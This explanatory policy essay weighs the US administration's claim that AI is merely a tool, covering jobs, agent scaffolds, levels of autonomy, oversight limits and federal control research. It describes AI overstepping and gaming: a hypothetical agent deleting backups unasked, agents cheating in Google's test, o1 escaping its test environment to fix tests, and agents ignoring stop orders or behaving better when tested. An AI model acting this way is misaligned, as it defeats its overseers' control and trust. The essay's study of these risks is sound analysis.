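- The Labor and Education departments, among others, should make AI skills a core aim of the education and workforce programs they fund, according to CUPA-HR, an association for university human-resources staff.
- The government should clarify that employers can often reimburse workers for AI training tax-free, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains.
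- A new AI Workforce Research Hub should assess how AI affects the labor market, according to a summary by Michele Hujber.
- Workers should have access to retraining for an economy that uses more AI.

These measures are more cautious than the promise. If the White House were certain that AI would only complement people's work, it would have less need for a research hub to find out what AI does to jobs. It is prudent to prepare in case the promise is wrong, and some training would be useful either way, since a bookkeeper may need to learn new software to keep her job or to find another one.

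The Department of Labor named two parts of the plan in which it has a role: empowering workers "in the Age of AI" and training skilled workers for AI infrastructure. The second does not depend on AI being a tool. An electrician who wires a data center earns a wage from AI without using it, and her job is secure only as long as companies keep building data centers or need repairs.

Officials then promoted the training in the same terms. In August 2025, the deputy labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, tried a flight simulator at Liberty University to see how AI helps train pilots. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*, Sonderling (2025) called AI "a tool that can unlock new high-paying jobs" and greater fulfillment. In January 2026, Kratsios told the House that more than 250 companies had signed the first lady's pledge on AI education and committed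 hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Lima-Strong's transcript. These figures measure what companies have promised and don't show whether the people they train find better work.

Critics argue that training is not enough. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) cites lawyers who note that the plan does not mention discrimination, pay or other legal problems that can arise when employers use AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's AI Plan Promises Jobs, Not a Seat at the Table*, whose title recalls Vance's promise in Paris, asks who decides whether a company eliminates a job and who protects workers who warn about AI that is out of control. Training does not give workers a say in whether their employers use AI to help them or replace them.

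At the January hearing, Representative Haley Stevens objected that the administration had repeatedly tried to eliminate the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal program that helps small and midsize manufacturers adopt new technology. By her figures, its Michigan center created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024. Kratsios replied that the Commerce Department runs the program and that he would like to discuss it with the commerce secretary. If Stevens is right about what the program does, eliminating it would make it harder for small factories to get the tools the administration wants them to adopt.

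### What happens if output per worker doubles?

Even when AI is a tool, its effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means a small percentage cut in price raises the quantity sold by about the same percentage. The quantity rises by less if the elasticity is below 1 and by more if it is above 1.

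In a hypothetical town, 100 translators each translate 10 pages a day and earn $200. Labor is the only cost, so a page costs $20. The town buys 1,000 pages a day. Then AI doubles each translator's output to 20 pages a day. If their daily pay stays the same and the price falls as much as the cost, a page now costs $10.

With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies the number of pages sold by 2^*e*. Each page needs half as much labor as before, so employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e* − 1).

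| Elasticity of demand | Pages sold per day | Translators needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | down 29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | up 41% |

The AI is a tool in all three cases, and each person who uses it produces twice as much. Yet 29 translators lose their jobs in the first case, and the town hires 41 more in the third. Which case applies depends on whether people want many more translations at half the price, and we can't learn that from the fact that AI is a tool.

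The example also shows why Vance's promise of higher wages makes his promise about jobs harder to keep. So far, customers have received the whole benefit. Suppose the translators' pay rises by half, to $300 a day. A page then costs $15. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the town buys only about 1,540 pages and needs 77 translators instead of 100. To keep all 100 employed at the higher wage, demand would have to respond more strongly to lower prices, with an elasticity of about 2.4.

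The result could change if the example included other occupations, because customers who save money on translations may spend it on something else, which creates work for other people. This supports Vance's optimism about the economy as a whole, though a translator may not be able to do the new work. The example also assumes that every page still needs a translator. If AI can translate a page on its own, the town can buy ten times as many pages without hiring anyone.

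### Layoffs and entry-level jobs in 2026

At the Milken Institute in May 2026, Julia Boorstin asked Kratsios about recent layoffs at Meta, Amazon and Oracle and about the fear that AI would take entry-level jobs in particular. He pointed to the Labor Department's apprenticeships and retraining programs. He said that companies are "not necessarily going to be eliminating jobs and then never hiring anyone again", and he hoped they would do much more to retrain their own workers. Kratsios thus allowed that companies might eliminate jobs, a much weaker position than Vance's claim that AI will never replace human beings.

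Kratsios was more enthusiastic about small businesses. He said it has never been easier to start a disruptive company, because teams of one or two people can now do things that used to be much harder. AI is clearly a useful tool for those founders, but its effect on employment is less certain. A founder who can do her own accounts, advertising and programming with AI may start a company she could not otherwise afford, but she may also hire nobody.

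When Boorstin asked whether layoffs at larger companies would affect unemployment figures, Kratsios said he was not a labor economist and could not speak to that, but he was optimistic "in the fullness of time". He said the economy had come through the Industrial Revolution and other upheavals, and each time Americans had created industries nobody had imagined. History gives some support to this view, and the translators' example leaves out this kind of new work. But "in the fullness of time" could mean decades. A person who loses her job at 50 may retire before the new industry arrives, and even a strong long-run record does not show how quickly people will recover from the next change.

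In January 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren told Kratsios that manufacturing employment was down by 68,000 and that the country had lost 161,000 blue-collar jobs in the previous year. She did not show that AI caused the losses, and tariffs or weak demand could also have contributed. But the figures are awkward for Vance, who told investors in March 2025 that the country was on the cusp of a "great American industrial comeback" and cited 10,000 new manufacturing jobs in the latest monthly report.

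AI can help one worker and replace another in the same office. Suppose a law partner used to give research to two new graduates each year, and now does it herself with AI in an afternoon. She is more productive, probably earns more, and would agree with Vance that AI is a tool, but she no longer hires the graduates, so they never get to use it.

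## Is AI a tool, and when does it stop being one?

The law partner who does her research with AI is using a tool in the ordinary sense. She chooses the question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. AI stops being a tool in that sense when it chooses the steps itself and carries them out before anybody can check them. The same model can work in either way, depending on what people connect it to and what they let it do. So officials are right to call some AI systems tools. They may also be right that people should be responsible for what the others do, but that does not show that people control those systems.

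### The case for the tool framing

Shyam Sankar makes the case more forcefully than most officials. He does not work for the White House. He is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to businesses and the military, so he has a commercial interest in its adoption. In a 2026 essay for Fox News, he wrote that people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who expect it to bring doom both "neglect human agency". He argued that AI cannot eliminate jobs by itself, because people will use it to cut jobs or create them. Nor can it decide to oppress anybody, though people may build AI tools that erode civil liberties. One of his examples is an intensive-care nurse who learned to use AI so that she could spend more time with her patients.

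In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, technologies they consider normal even though both transformed society. In their newsletter, which now shares the paper's title, they also distinguish capability from power. Capability is a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let it do. A model that can write a flawless payment program has no power over anyone's money until somebody gives it the password to a bank account. They write that however capable AI becomes, "we can choose to ensure that AI remains a tool".

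Put together, these arguments give the tool framing four premises:

1. People build AI systems and decide where to deploy them.
2. Responsibility for what the systems do should therefore stay with people.
3. Talk of independent machines hides the choices those people made.
4. Policy should therefore respond to demonstrated uses, and not to predictions about what machines might one day do by themselves.

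These premises don't include the claim that AI systems do only what people intend. The argument needs a claim like this to show that governments can deal with AI entirely by regulating the people who make and use it. If a system often does things nobody chose, rules about people's choices won't cover some of what it does.

The advocates also disagree about oversight. Sankar wants no "AI governance" committees, and he calls every layer of process between workers and their jobs deadweight. Kapoor and Narayanan expect businesses to have strong incentives to deploy AI only with adequate oversight, and they want those incentives strengthened. In their view, AI stays a tool because people keep supervising it, and Sankar would presumably consider some of that supervision deadweight.

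### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot send an email or delete a file. Developers turn it into an agent by building a scaffold around it. In a May 2026 post with three colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a scaffold as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that lets a model act autonomously. Their example is Claude Code, the scaffold that lets Anthropic's Claude models work as coding agents. An agent of this kind usually has five parts:

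- **A goal**, often in the user's own words, which the scaffold keeps in the text it sends to the model.
- **A loop of planning and acting.** The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of possible actions. The model produces text that names an action. The scaffold carries out that action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
- **Access to other software**, such as a browser, a database or the command line of a computer.
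- **Memory**, typically notes or files, so that the work can go on for longer than the model could manage in one input.
- **Permissions**, which determine what the agent can open, change or spend, and what it needs a person to approve.

The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

Suppose a museum's membership secretary asks an agent to remove duplicate records from a database. The model first produces a command that counts the members, and the scaffold runs it and returns the number 41,000. The model then produces a command that lists people with the same name and address. If that command fails, the error message goes into the next input and the model produces a different command. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, whereas even a complicated ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer has already written.

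Agents are useful in large part because they can get around errors, but this also makes them harder to control. A program that keeps trying until it reaches a goal may treat a deliberately locked file much like one that failed to open by accident.

### One model in three settings

The secretary could use the same model in three ways. She could ask it how people usually find duplicate records, then do the work herself. She could ask it to draft code that merges the duplicates, then run the code herself. Or she could give it access to the database, tell it to clean up the records, and go home while it writes and runs its own code for six hours.

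| | It answers a question | It drafts code that she runs | It runs code for six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The secretary | The secretary | The secretary sets the main goal, and the model sets smaller ones along the way |
| Who picks the steps? | The secretary | The model proposes them, and she accepts or changes them | The model |
| Who could stop it in time? | The secretary, by ignoring the answer | The secretary, if she understands the code | Anyone who is watching, or a limit that someone set beforehand |

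The model is equally capable in all three settings, and only its power changes. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power, and means that whether AI is a tool cannot depend on the model alone.

When the model drafts code, the secretary's control depends on whether she can read it. If she can't, her click on "run" protects the museum very little. When the agent works alone, she still chooses the goal. But suppose it runs while she is at home asleep and cannot use her authority to stop it. It finds a father and son with the same name and address and merges them into one member, and later, when the disk fills up, it deletes some old backups so that it can continue. She asked for neither of these things, although both helped to finish the job she did ask for.

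A real case from May 2026 has some of the same features on a much larger scale. Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues found that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not defined what would count as human intervention. People had therefore contributed more than the headline suggested, as advocates of the tool framing would predict. But Google also reported that the agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, which presumably nobody at Google wanted, and that the team then added measures against cheating and ran the task again. Kapoor and Narayanan still count the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

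### How much can one person check?

Suppose the museum hires somebody to watch the agent. The agent takes 1,000 actions an hour. The watcher can check one a minute, or 60 an hour, which is 6 percent of the agent's actions.

If one action in the 1,000 is harmful and the watcher picks actions at random, the chance of seeing it is also 6 percent. With *k* harmful actions, the chance of seeing at least one is roughly 1 − 0.94^*k*, or about 46 percent for ten. Even then, the watcher sees the action only after it has happened. The agent acts every 3.6 seconds, so it performs another 16 or 17 actions while the watcher examines one. If the museum runs 30 such agents, the same watcher sees 0.2 percent of their actions.

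The museum could instead require approval before every action. Each action would then take a little over a minute, and work that took the agent an hour would take almost 18 hours. The watcher would see every action, but the museum would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

A sensible compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only when an action looks risky. If 20 of the 1,000 actions delete files or spend money, the watcher can examine those 20 in 20 minutes. This might well save the backups. It would not prevent the agent from merging the father's and son's records, because merging records is what the agent is supposed to do, and no general rule would flag that merger as dangerous. Having another AI system read all 1,000 actions and pass the strange ones to a person would probably help a good deal, but the museum would then rely on the second system to catch a mistake that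 the first one missed.

### The dispute over "tool AI"

AI researchers and their critics were debating the distinction between tools and agents long before AI agents were sold as products. Karnofsky (2012) made the classic case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

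Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. He thought a far more capable AI could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent would calculate which action best achieves some aim. The tool would then explain the result to a person, while the agent would carry out the action. He believed that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out.

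Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool because he was afraid of agents. He thought that releasing a superintelligent agent to reshape the world would carry a more than 90 percent chance of catastrophe, even if experts had checked the theory behind it. Some people objected that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that the right response would then be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Karnofsky used "tool" for one AI design that developers could choose or reject, while the administration uses it for AI in general, including systems he would have called agents.

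Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later in 2012 that such a tool would be much harder to build safely than it sounds. A system that recommends plans still has to predict what people want, search through possible plans and decide how to explain its choice. Google Maps can show a driver a route, but if an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a doctor may have no way to verify the prediction. She must then either trust it or give up the possible cure. Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval. Cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and factory robots move parts without a worker approving each movement. He allowed that tools might be the better design but did not think this was obvious.

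A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described how tools become more autonomous in his work. He first writes a program that answers a question. Once it does so reliably, he lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. He called this a natural progression, and said that learning to do it without making a mess took long experience and many errors.

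In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen generalizes this observation, arguing that competition will push people from tools to agents for two reasons. One is economic. When a process has several steps, speeding up some of them helps less and less, because the slowest step determines the pace. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. At the museum, the person who approves every action accounts for about 94 percent of the delay. As the software improves, the employer gains more by removing that person.

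His other reason is that an agent can learn more from the same effort, because it can choose which experiment to run next or which source to look up, while a tool only receives fixed data. An agent can also behave as a tool by only giving answers, so in principle it should never have to perform worse than one.

Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, until they carry out its suggestions without thinking. In chess tournaments where players worked with computers, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided who won.

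His argument explains what firms will want better than it predicts what they will do. He concedes that regulation and the fear of very bad outcomes can slow or stop the change, although he thinks the pressure will remain. A hospital has reasons to keep a doctor in charge that do not apply to a firm trading shares in microseconds. The essay's title is a figure of speech, since in his economic argument it is buyers who want agents.

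*Tools want to become agents* suggests that if somebody asks an AI planning tool for the best way to use the available resources, the best plan might be to let the AI itself act, since it is one of those resources. A person would still have to agree, but the recommendation could be correct and free of deception, which would make it hard to refuse.

In his 2019 work on AI services, Eric Drexler suggested a middle course in which people would use many AI services, each with a limited task, instead of a single general agent. At the museum, one service might find possible duplicates, another might draft the mergers and a third might protect the backups. This would make faults easier to find and limit the damage each service could do. But Drexler did not think that services removed the worry about agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote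 that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated".

Language models have given both sides some support. As Karnofsky expected, developers built very capable systems that mostly answered questions. But developers then needed only a fairly simple scaffold to turn them into agents, which fits Gwern's view better. Gwern had thought the idea that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate one.

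### Levels of autonomy

More recent work treats the difference between tools and agents as a matter of degree, an idea older than modern AI. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), it goes back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines, and the car industry now uses a similar scale for automated driving.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role:

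- **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only in particular cases, such as a risky action or a problem it cannot solve.
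- **Observer:** the agent makes the decisions, and the user watches.

They illustrate the levels with one agent that is asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. When the user is an operator, she decides to search the web and the agent suggests search terms. When she is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that she edits, and she might do the data analysis herself. When she is a consultant, she can comment on the agent's work and pause it, but may have no way to take over.

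Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs without supervision. These distinctions support the claim that people can choose to keep AI a tool.

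However, their definition of a user includes other AI agents. Suppose the museum's agent gives part of its work to a second agent and approves each of that agent's steps. The second agent has very little autonomy on this scale, because its operator directs everything it does. But the operator is also software, and there may be no person watching either of them. To find out whether people are in control, we would have to follow the chain of users until we reach a person.

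The levels also describe how much a developer intends an agent to do alone. They cannot guarantee that it will stay within its role. An agent designed to ask before deleting anything may still delete something without asking.

*Defining AI Agents*, a survey published in September 2026, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, citing a 2025 source. Whether this is true depends on how strictly one defines "fully", since people still start the agents and pay for the computers. But an agent can escape supervision for a few hours without being fully autonomous, and people were nominally in charge of the OpenAI systems that broke out of their constraints in 2026.

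### How well the premises hold up

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it until its outputs score well, so the people who build and deploy it do not write the rules it ends up following. *Aren't AIs just tools*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that engineers cannot get a docile tool simply by wishing for one. It claims that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A few such episodes do not establish a general law, and better training might prevent many of them, but they show that a company can deliberately build and deploy a system and still be surprised by what it does.

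Surprise matters because we rely on tools to be predictable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, since reliability lags behind. Two agents might each handle 95 records out of 100 correctly. If one always fails on names with accents, the museum can keep those records away from it, but it cannot plan around the other's mistakes if they are random.

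The premise that talk of independent machines hides human choices is also sound, as Google's "single prompt" shows. An executive who announces that "the AI" rejected someone's insurance claim leaves out whoever bought the system and set its rules. But calling every system a tool can hide choices too. The museum's most important decision was to let the agent work overnight with permission to delete files. If the secretary was using a tool in all three settings, we learn nothing about that decision from the word. Kapoor and Narayanan's own advice, to choose to keep AI a tool, makes sense only if people could choose otherwise.

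The advice to wait for demonstrated uses has more serious opponents, including the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he largely agrees with them about the economy but thinks that AI acquires dangerous capabilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action.

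They reply that such action has serious drawbacks: it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, often burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and may bypass normal democratic procedures. They add that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, while the core techniques for building AI are widely known. They would rather invest in defenses throughout society, but they do not reject precaution altogether. They ask for a stronger justification when the evidence is weaker, and they think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

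This suggests a modest change to the premise, so that policy follows demonstrated behavior, including behavior in tests, and not only demonstrated uses. If an agent ignores an order to stop during a laboratory test, we learn something about it before any customer has used it. A government that waited for the same failure in a hospital would have better evidence, but someone would already have been harmed.

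The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk. Alignment means giving an AI system the aims people want it to have, while control means restricting and monitoring it whatever its aims are. The museum example gives some reason to share this doubt, since a person can monitor only a small part of what a fast agent does. But control may still work, because limited permissions and good backups protect the museum even when nobody is watching.

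The disagreement may partly depend on how quickly agents improve. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has acknowledged he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The long-running agents he and his colleagues described in May 2026 are closer to such an assistant, although they wrote only of "certain kinds of tasks".

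### Being responsible and being in control

The strongest of the four premises is that people should remain responsible for what an AI system does. But this is a moral claim, and it doesn't establish the factual claim that the system does only what those people intend, which could still be false.

We already accept this about dogs. If a dog gets out of the garden and bites the mail carrier, the owner should pay, even if she had shut the gate and meant the mail carrier no harm. Holding her responsible doesn't imply that the dog did what she wanted. We hold owners responsible partly because dogs act on their own, since the owner is the person best placed to train the dog and mend the fence. In the same way, the museum should answer to the father and son for their lost membership, although nobody there wanted to merge them.

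So Sankar's claim that people must not blame AI for their own decisions is compatible with a critic's claim that an agent may do things that nobody decided. A problem arises only when someone draws a factual conclusion from the moral claim, arguing that because a person is always responsible, a person must always be in control.

People are more likely to control an AI agent if they are responsible for what it does. A museum that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to limit the agent's permissions and to keep a copy of its records where the agent cannot reach them. But the museum will take these precautions only if somebody there has considered that the agent might do something nobody asked for.

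## What place do the policy documents give to loss of control?

Administration officials have considered that an AI system might do something nobody asked for, but their policy documents seldom address this possibility. The main exception is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain what a model does and calls for research on controlling such systems. The other main documents mostly attribute harm to people, such as biased developers, foreign adversaries and criminals.

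| Document | Risks | Who causes the harm | What officials ordered or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14179, January 2025 | Ideological bias; policies that hold back innovation | Developers with a social agenda; the Biden administration | An action plan, and a review of everything done under Biden's order |
| Statement on CAISI, June 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign influence | Mostly adversaries and other attackers | Testing of models together with the companies that make them |
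| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Slow adoption, bias, national security threats, unpredictable models | Regulators, developers and adversaries, but sometimes the model itself | Research on interpretability, control and robustness; tests of frontier models |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Harm to children, conflicting state laws, dangers from advanced models | Companies and state legislators; unspecified for advanced models | One national law, and more federal capacity to evaluate models |
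| Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyberattacks that use AI; theft of American technology | Adversaries and criminals | Stronger networks, secret cyber benchmarks, voluntary early access, prosecutions |

### From safety to "demonstrable risks"

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and a few days later he set out his own policy in Executive Order 14179. The order's text in the Federal Register contains one complaint about AI itself, that systems may have "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Even this fault comes from people, since someone has to engineer a social agenda.

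Trump also objected to Biden's policies, and told his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's executive order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, or propose doing so. Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

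None of this required agencies to drop safety measures that didn't obstruct anything. But in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift in emphasis from AI safety, such as giving AI human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. If a hospital uses software to order medicines, safety includes preventing the software from ordering the wrong dose on its own, while security includes preventing a hacker from making it do so.

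The government's AI testing body changed its name in the same spirit. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its headline. CIO Dive quotes his complaint that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The change was smaller than this language suggests, since according to NIST (2025) the center would stay inside the standards agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing.

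Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick wanted the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI. The word "demonstrable" does not exclude loss of control, because a laboratory can demonstrate that an agent ignores an order to stop. Lutnick even spoke of finding threats "within systems". But his examples are weapons and attacks, so a center with limited staff will probably begin with those.

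### Research on control in the AI Action Plan

The frankest official passage on loss of control is in the White House's AI Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behavior hard to predict, which makes it hard to use in defense or anywhere else where lives are at stake.

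This is an awkward admission for the tool framing, since the maker of a drill can normally explain what it does. The White House proposed three responses:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, should start a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would cover interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail.
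- The next national plan for AI research should give priority to the same three subjects.
- Several agencies should organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

The White House named no sum for any of them, and they were only recommendations. When a senator pressed Kratsios about another part of the plan, he stressed that it "isn't a policy document" but a set of recommended actions (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*).

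The plan also covers testing at some length. CAISI should work with frontier model developers to evaluate national security risks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It should help agencies run their own evaluations and meet with researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. It should also test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which is different from testing whether an agent stays within its instructions.

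The research on control was again meant to support adoption. The White House wrote that if the research succeeds, the country will be better able to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. A method for keeping an agent within its limits works whatever the sponsor's motive, though someone worried about losing control might find this motive the wrong one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged that all three proposals seemed useful for the security of frontier AI.

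By June 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA had announced the proposed program under the name AI Forge. They brought together AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges. The part on control aims to obtain strong evidence that today's models behave reliably and within bounds, and to prepare for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The second aim is very close to the worry about loss of control, and officials trace the program directly to the Action Plan, so the administration has not excluded the subject.

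The program was still small and at an early stage in the summer of 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* mentions nearly 130 responses to its request for information, which suggests that universities were interested. But GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the program's research forum, showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects in late August, more than a year after the Action Plan. Each first-round project could cost at most $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing, and would last 12 months, so a team that won an award that autumn would finish in autumn 2027.

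A hundred projects at the maximum would cost $150 million. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so the projects would cost about 0.02 percent of that. The comparison is rough, since companies also pay for safety research and good research doesn't always cost much, but it gives some sense of how much the government was spending on control compared with what it was encouraging companies to build.

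### Why Kratsios distrusts "speculative risks"

In New Delhi, Kratsios criticized governments for focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" instead of "concrete opportunities". His reasons deserve an answer even from people who think loss of control is a serious danger.

He thinks rules about risk, like conflicting state laws, protect established companies. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $5 million for safety tests. That is 10 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The argument works well against a rule that covers every developer. It is weaker against a rule that covers only the few most capable models, because a company that can afford to train one can usually afford to test it.

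He also thinks that such rules centralize power. In the Senate he accused the Biden administration of wanting "only a small handful" of companies to build language models, so that it could control them through federal standards. In New Delhi he said that "risk-focused obsessions" become excuses for bureaucratic management. An office that can forbid a model has a great deal of power, and a government could abuse it. But testing a model doesn't require that power. An independent laboratory could publish the finding that an agent does not stop when ordered to, and let customers decide whether to buy it.

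His third reason is that fear slows adoption. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned when it could have brought abundance. Regulation did make nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build. So did the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which frightened the public and gave regulators a reason to act. An advocate of AI could therefore draw the opposite lesson and try hard to prevent the first serious accident. Kratsios partly accepts this, since he named trust as one of two main limits on American adoption.

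He did not explain what makes a risk speculative. If he meant any harm that has not happened yet, he applied the standard inconsistently, because three months later he told the Milken Institute that the government must be able to test for biological and nuclear threats that "future models" might pose. He was willing to prepare for a future danger, at least when it came from a model being good at something harmful.

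### What he told Congress

At the Senate hearing in September 2025, John Hickenlooper asked Kratsios how advanced the testing of AI models was. "Certainly not advanced enough," Kratsios replied. He said his "number one priority" for NIST, the federal standards agency, was measurement science, which he had described in July as CAISI's job. He said people were arguing about what to test, when the more important question was how to test it.

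He has a point. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 100 independent orders to stop, and it obeys every time. If the true chance of disobedience is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent. So the test cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the agent disobeys about 3 percent of such orders, or 300 in 10,000. If the agent behaves better when it detects a test, the result is even weaker evidence of obedience. Testers have to solve both problems before anyone can rely on the result.

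But someone also has to decide that obedience is worth measuring. A standards agency could get very good at measuring how well models write code without ever testing whether they stop when told to.

Funding is another difficulty. At the House hearing in January 2026, Kratsios again wanted NIST to focus on "advanced scientific metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement), and he welcomed the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk guidelines. But Trump's budget request had proposed cutting the agency by $325 million, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, though a compromise bill in Congress would have rejected the cut. Representative Haley Stevens said the cuts would hinder the agency's work on AI, which Kratsios had called his first priority.

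At the same hearing, Kratsios responded to concerns about Grok's sexualized images of real people by saying that misuse of technology "requires accountability", not "blanket restrictions" on its development. That answer fits the case fairly well, since a person typed each request, although the company also chose to let its chatbot comply. Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the Action Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI" and gave deepfakes as an example of a risk the administration had failed to act on.

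One Senate exchange came closer to the subject of control, when Senator Todd Young asked about automated laboratories for biotechnology. Kratsios imagined letting "the AI itself" work out which versions of an experiment to try and send them to the laboratory automatically. Such a system would be a full AI agent running a physical laboratory. He said it would make discovery dramatically faster, and Young asked whether it could "supercharge" innovation. Neither asked who would check an experiment before the laboratory ran it.

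### The 2026 framework and Claude Mythos

Trump presented his framework for a national AI law in March 2026. Two months later, at the Milken Institute, Kratsios said the law would replace 50 sets of state rules and require technology companies to give parents tools to decide what their children see and how AI interacts with them. The government would build up its capacity to "evaluate the risks associated with these models". According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework also recommended plans to "mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

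The phrase about evaluating risks is broad enough to include loss of control. Kratsios's examples were narrower. The most pressing was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic had not released it to the public. His interviewer, Julia Boorstin, said the company considered it too powerful for that and asked what he thought of a limited release.

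Kratsios called Mythos "an opportunity". Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed. If a program's owner uses Mythos to find and fix one, a criminal who gets a similar model six months later can't exploit it. Kratsios hoped that giving the model to defenders first would let the country build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world". The national cyber director was running the effort. Defenders also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Kratsios said had strong cyber skills too.

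This is a sensible plan, and probably the best example of what the tool framing does well. The same skill can help an attacker or a defender, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. But the plan is based on the assumption that the threat comes from outside. To find the weaknesses in a hospital's network, a defender has to let the model examine that network, perhaps with permission to change things. If the model then goes beyond its instructions, it already has access to the network.

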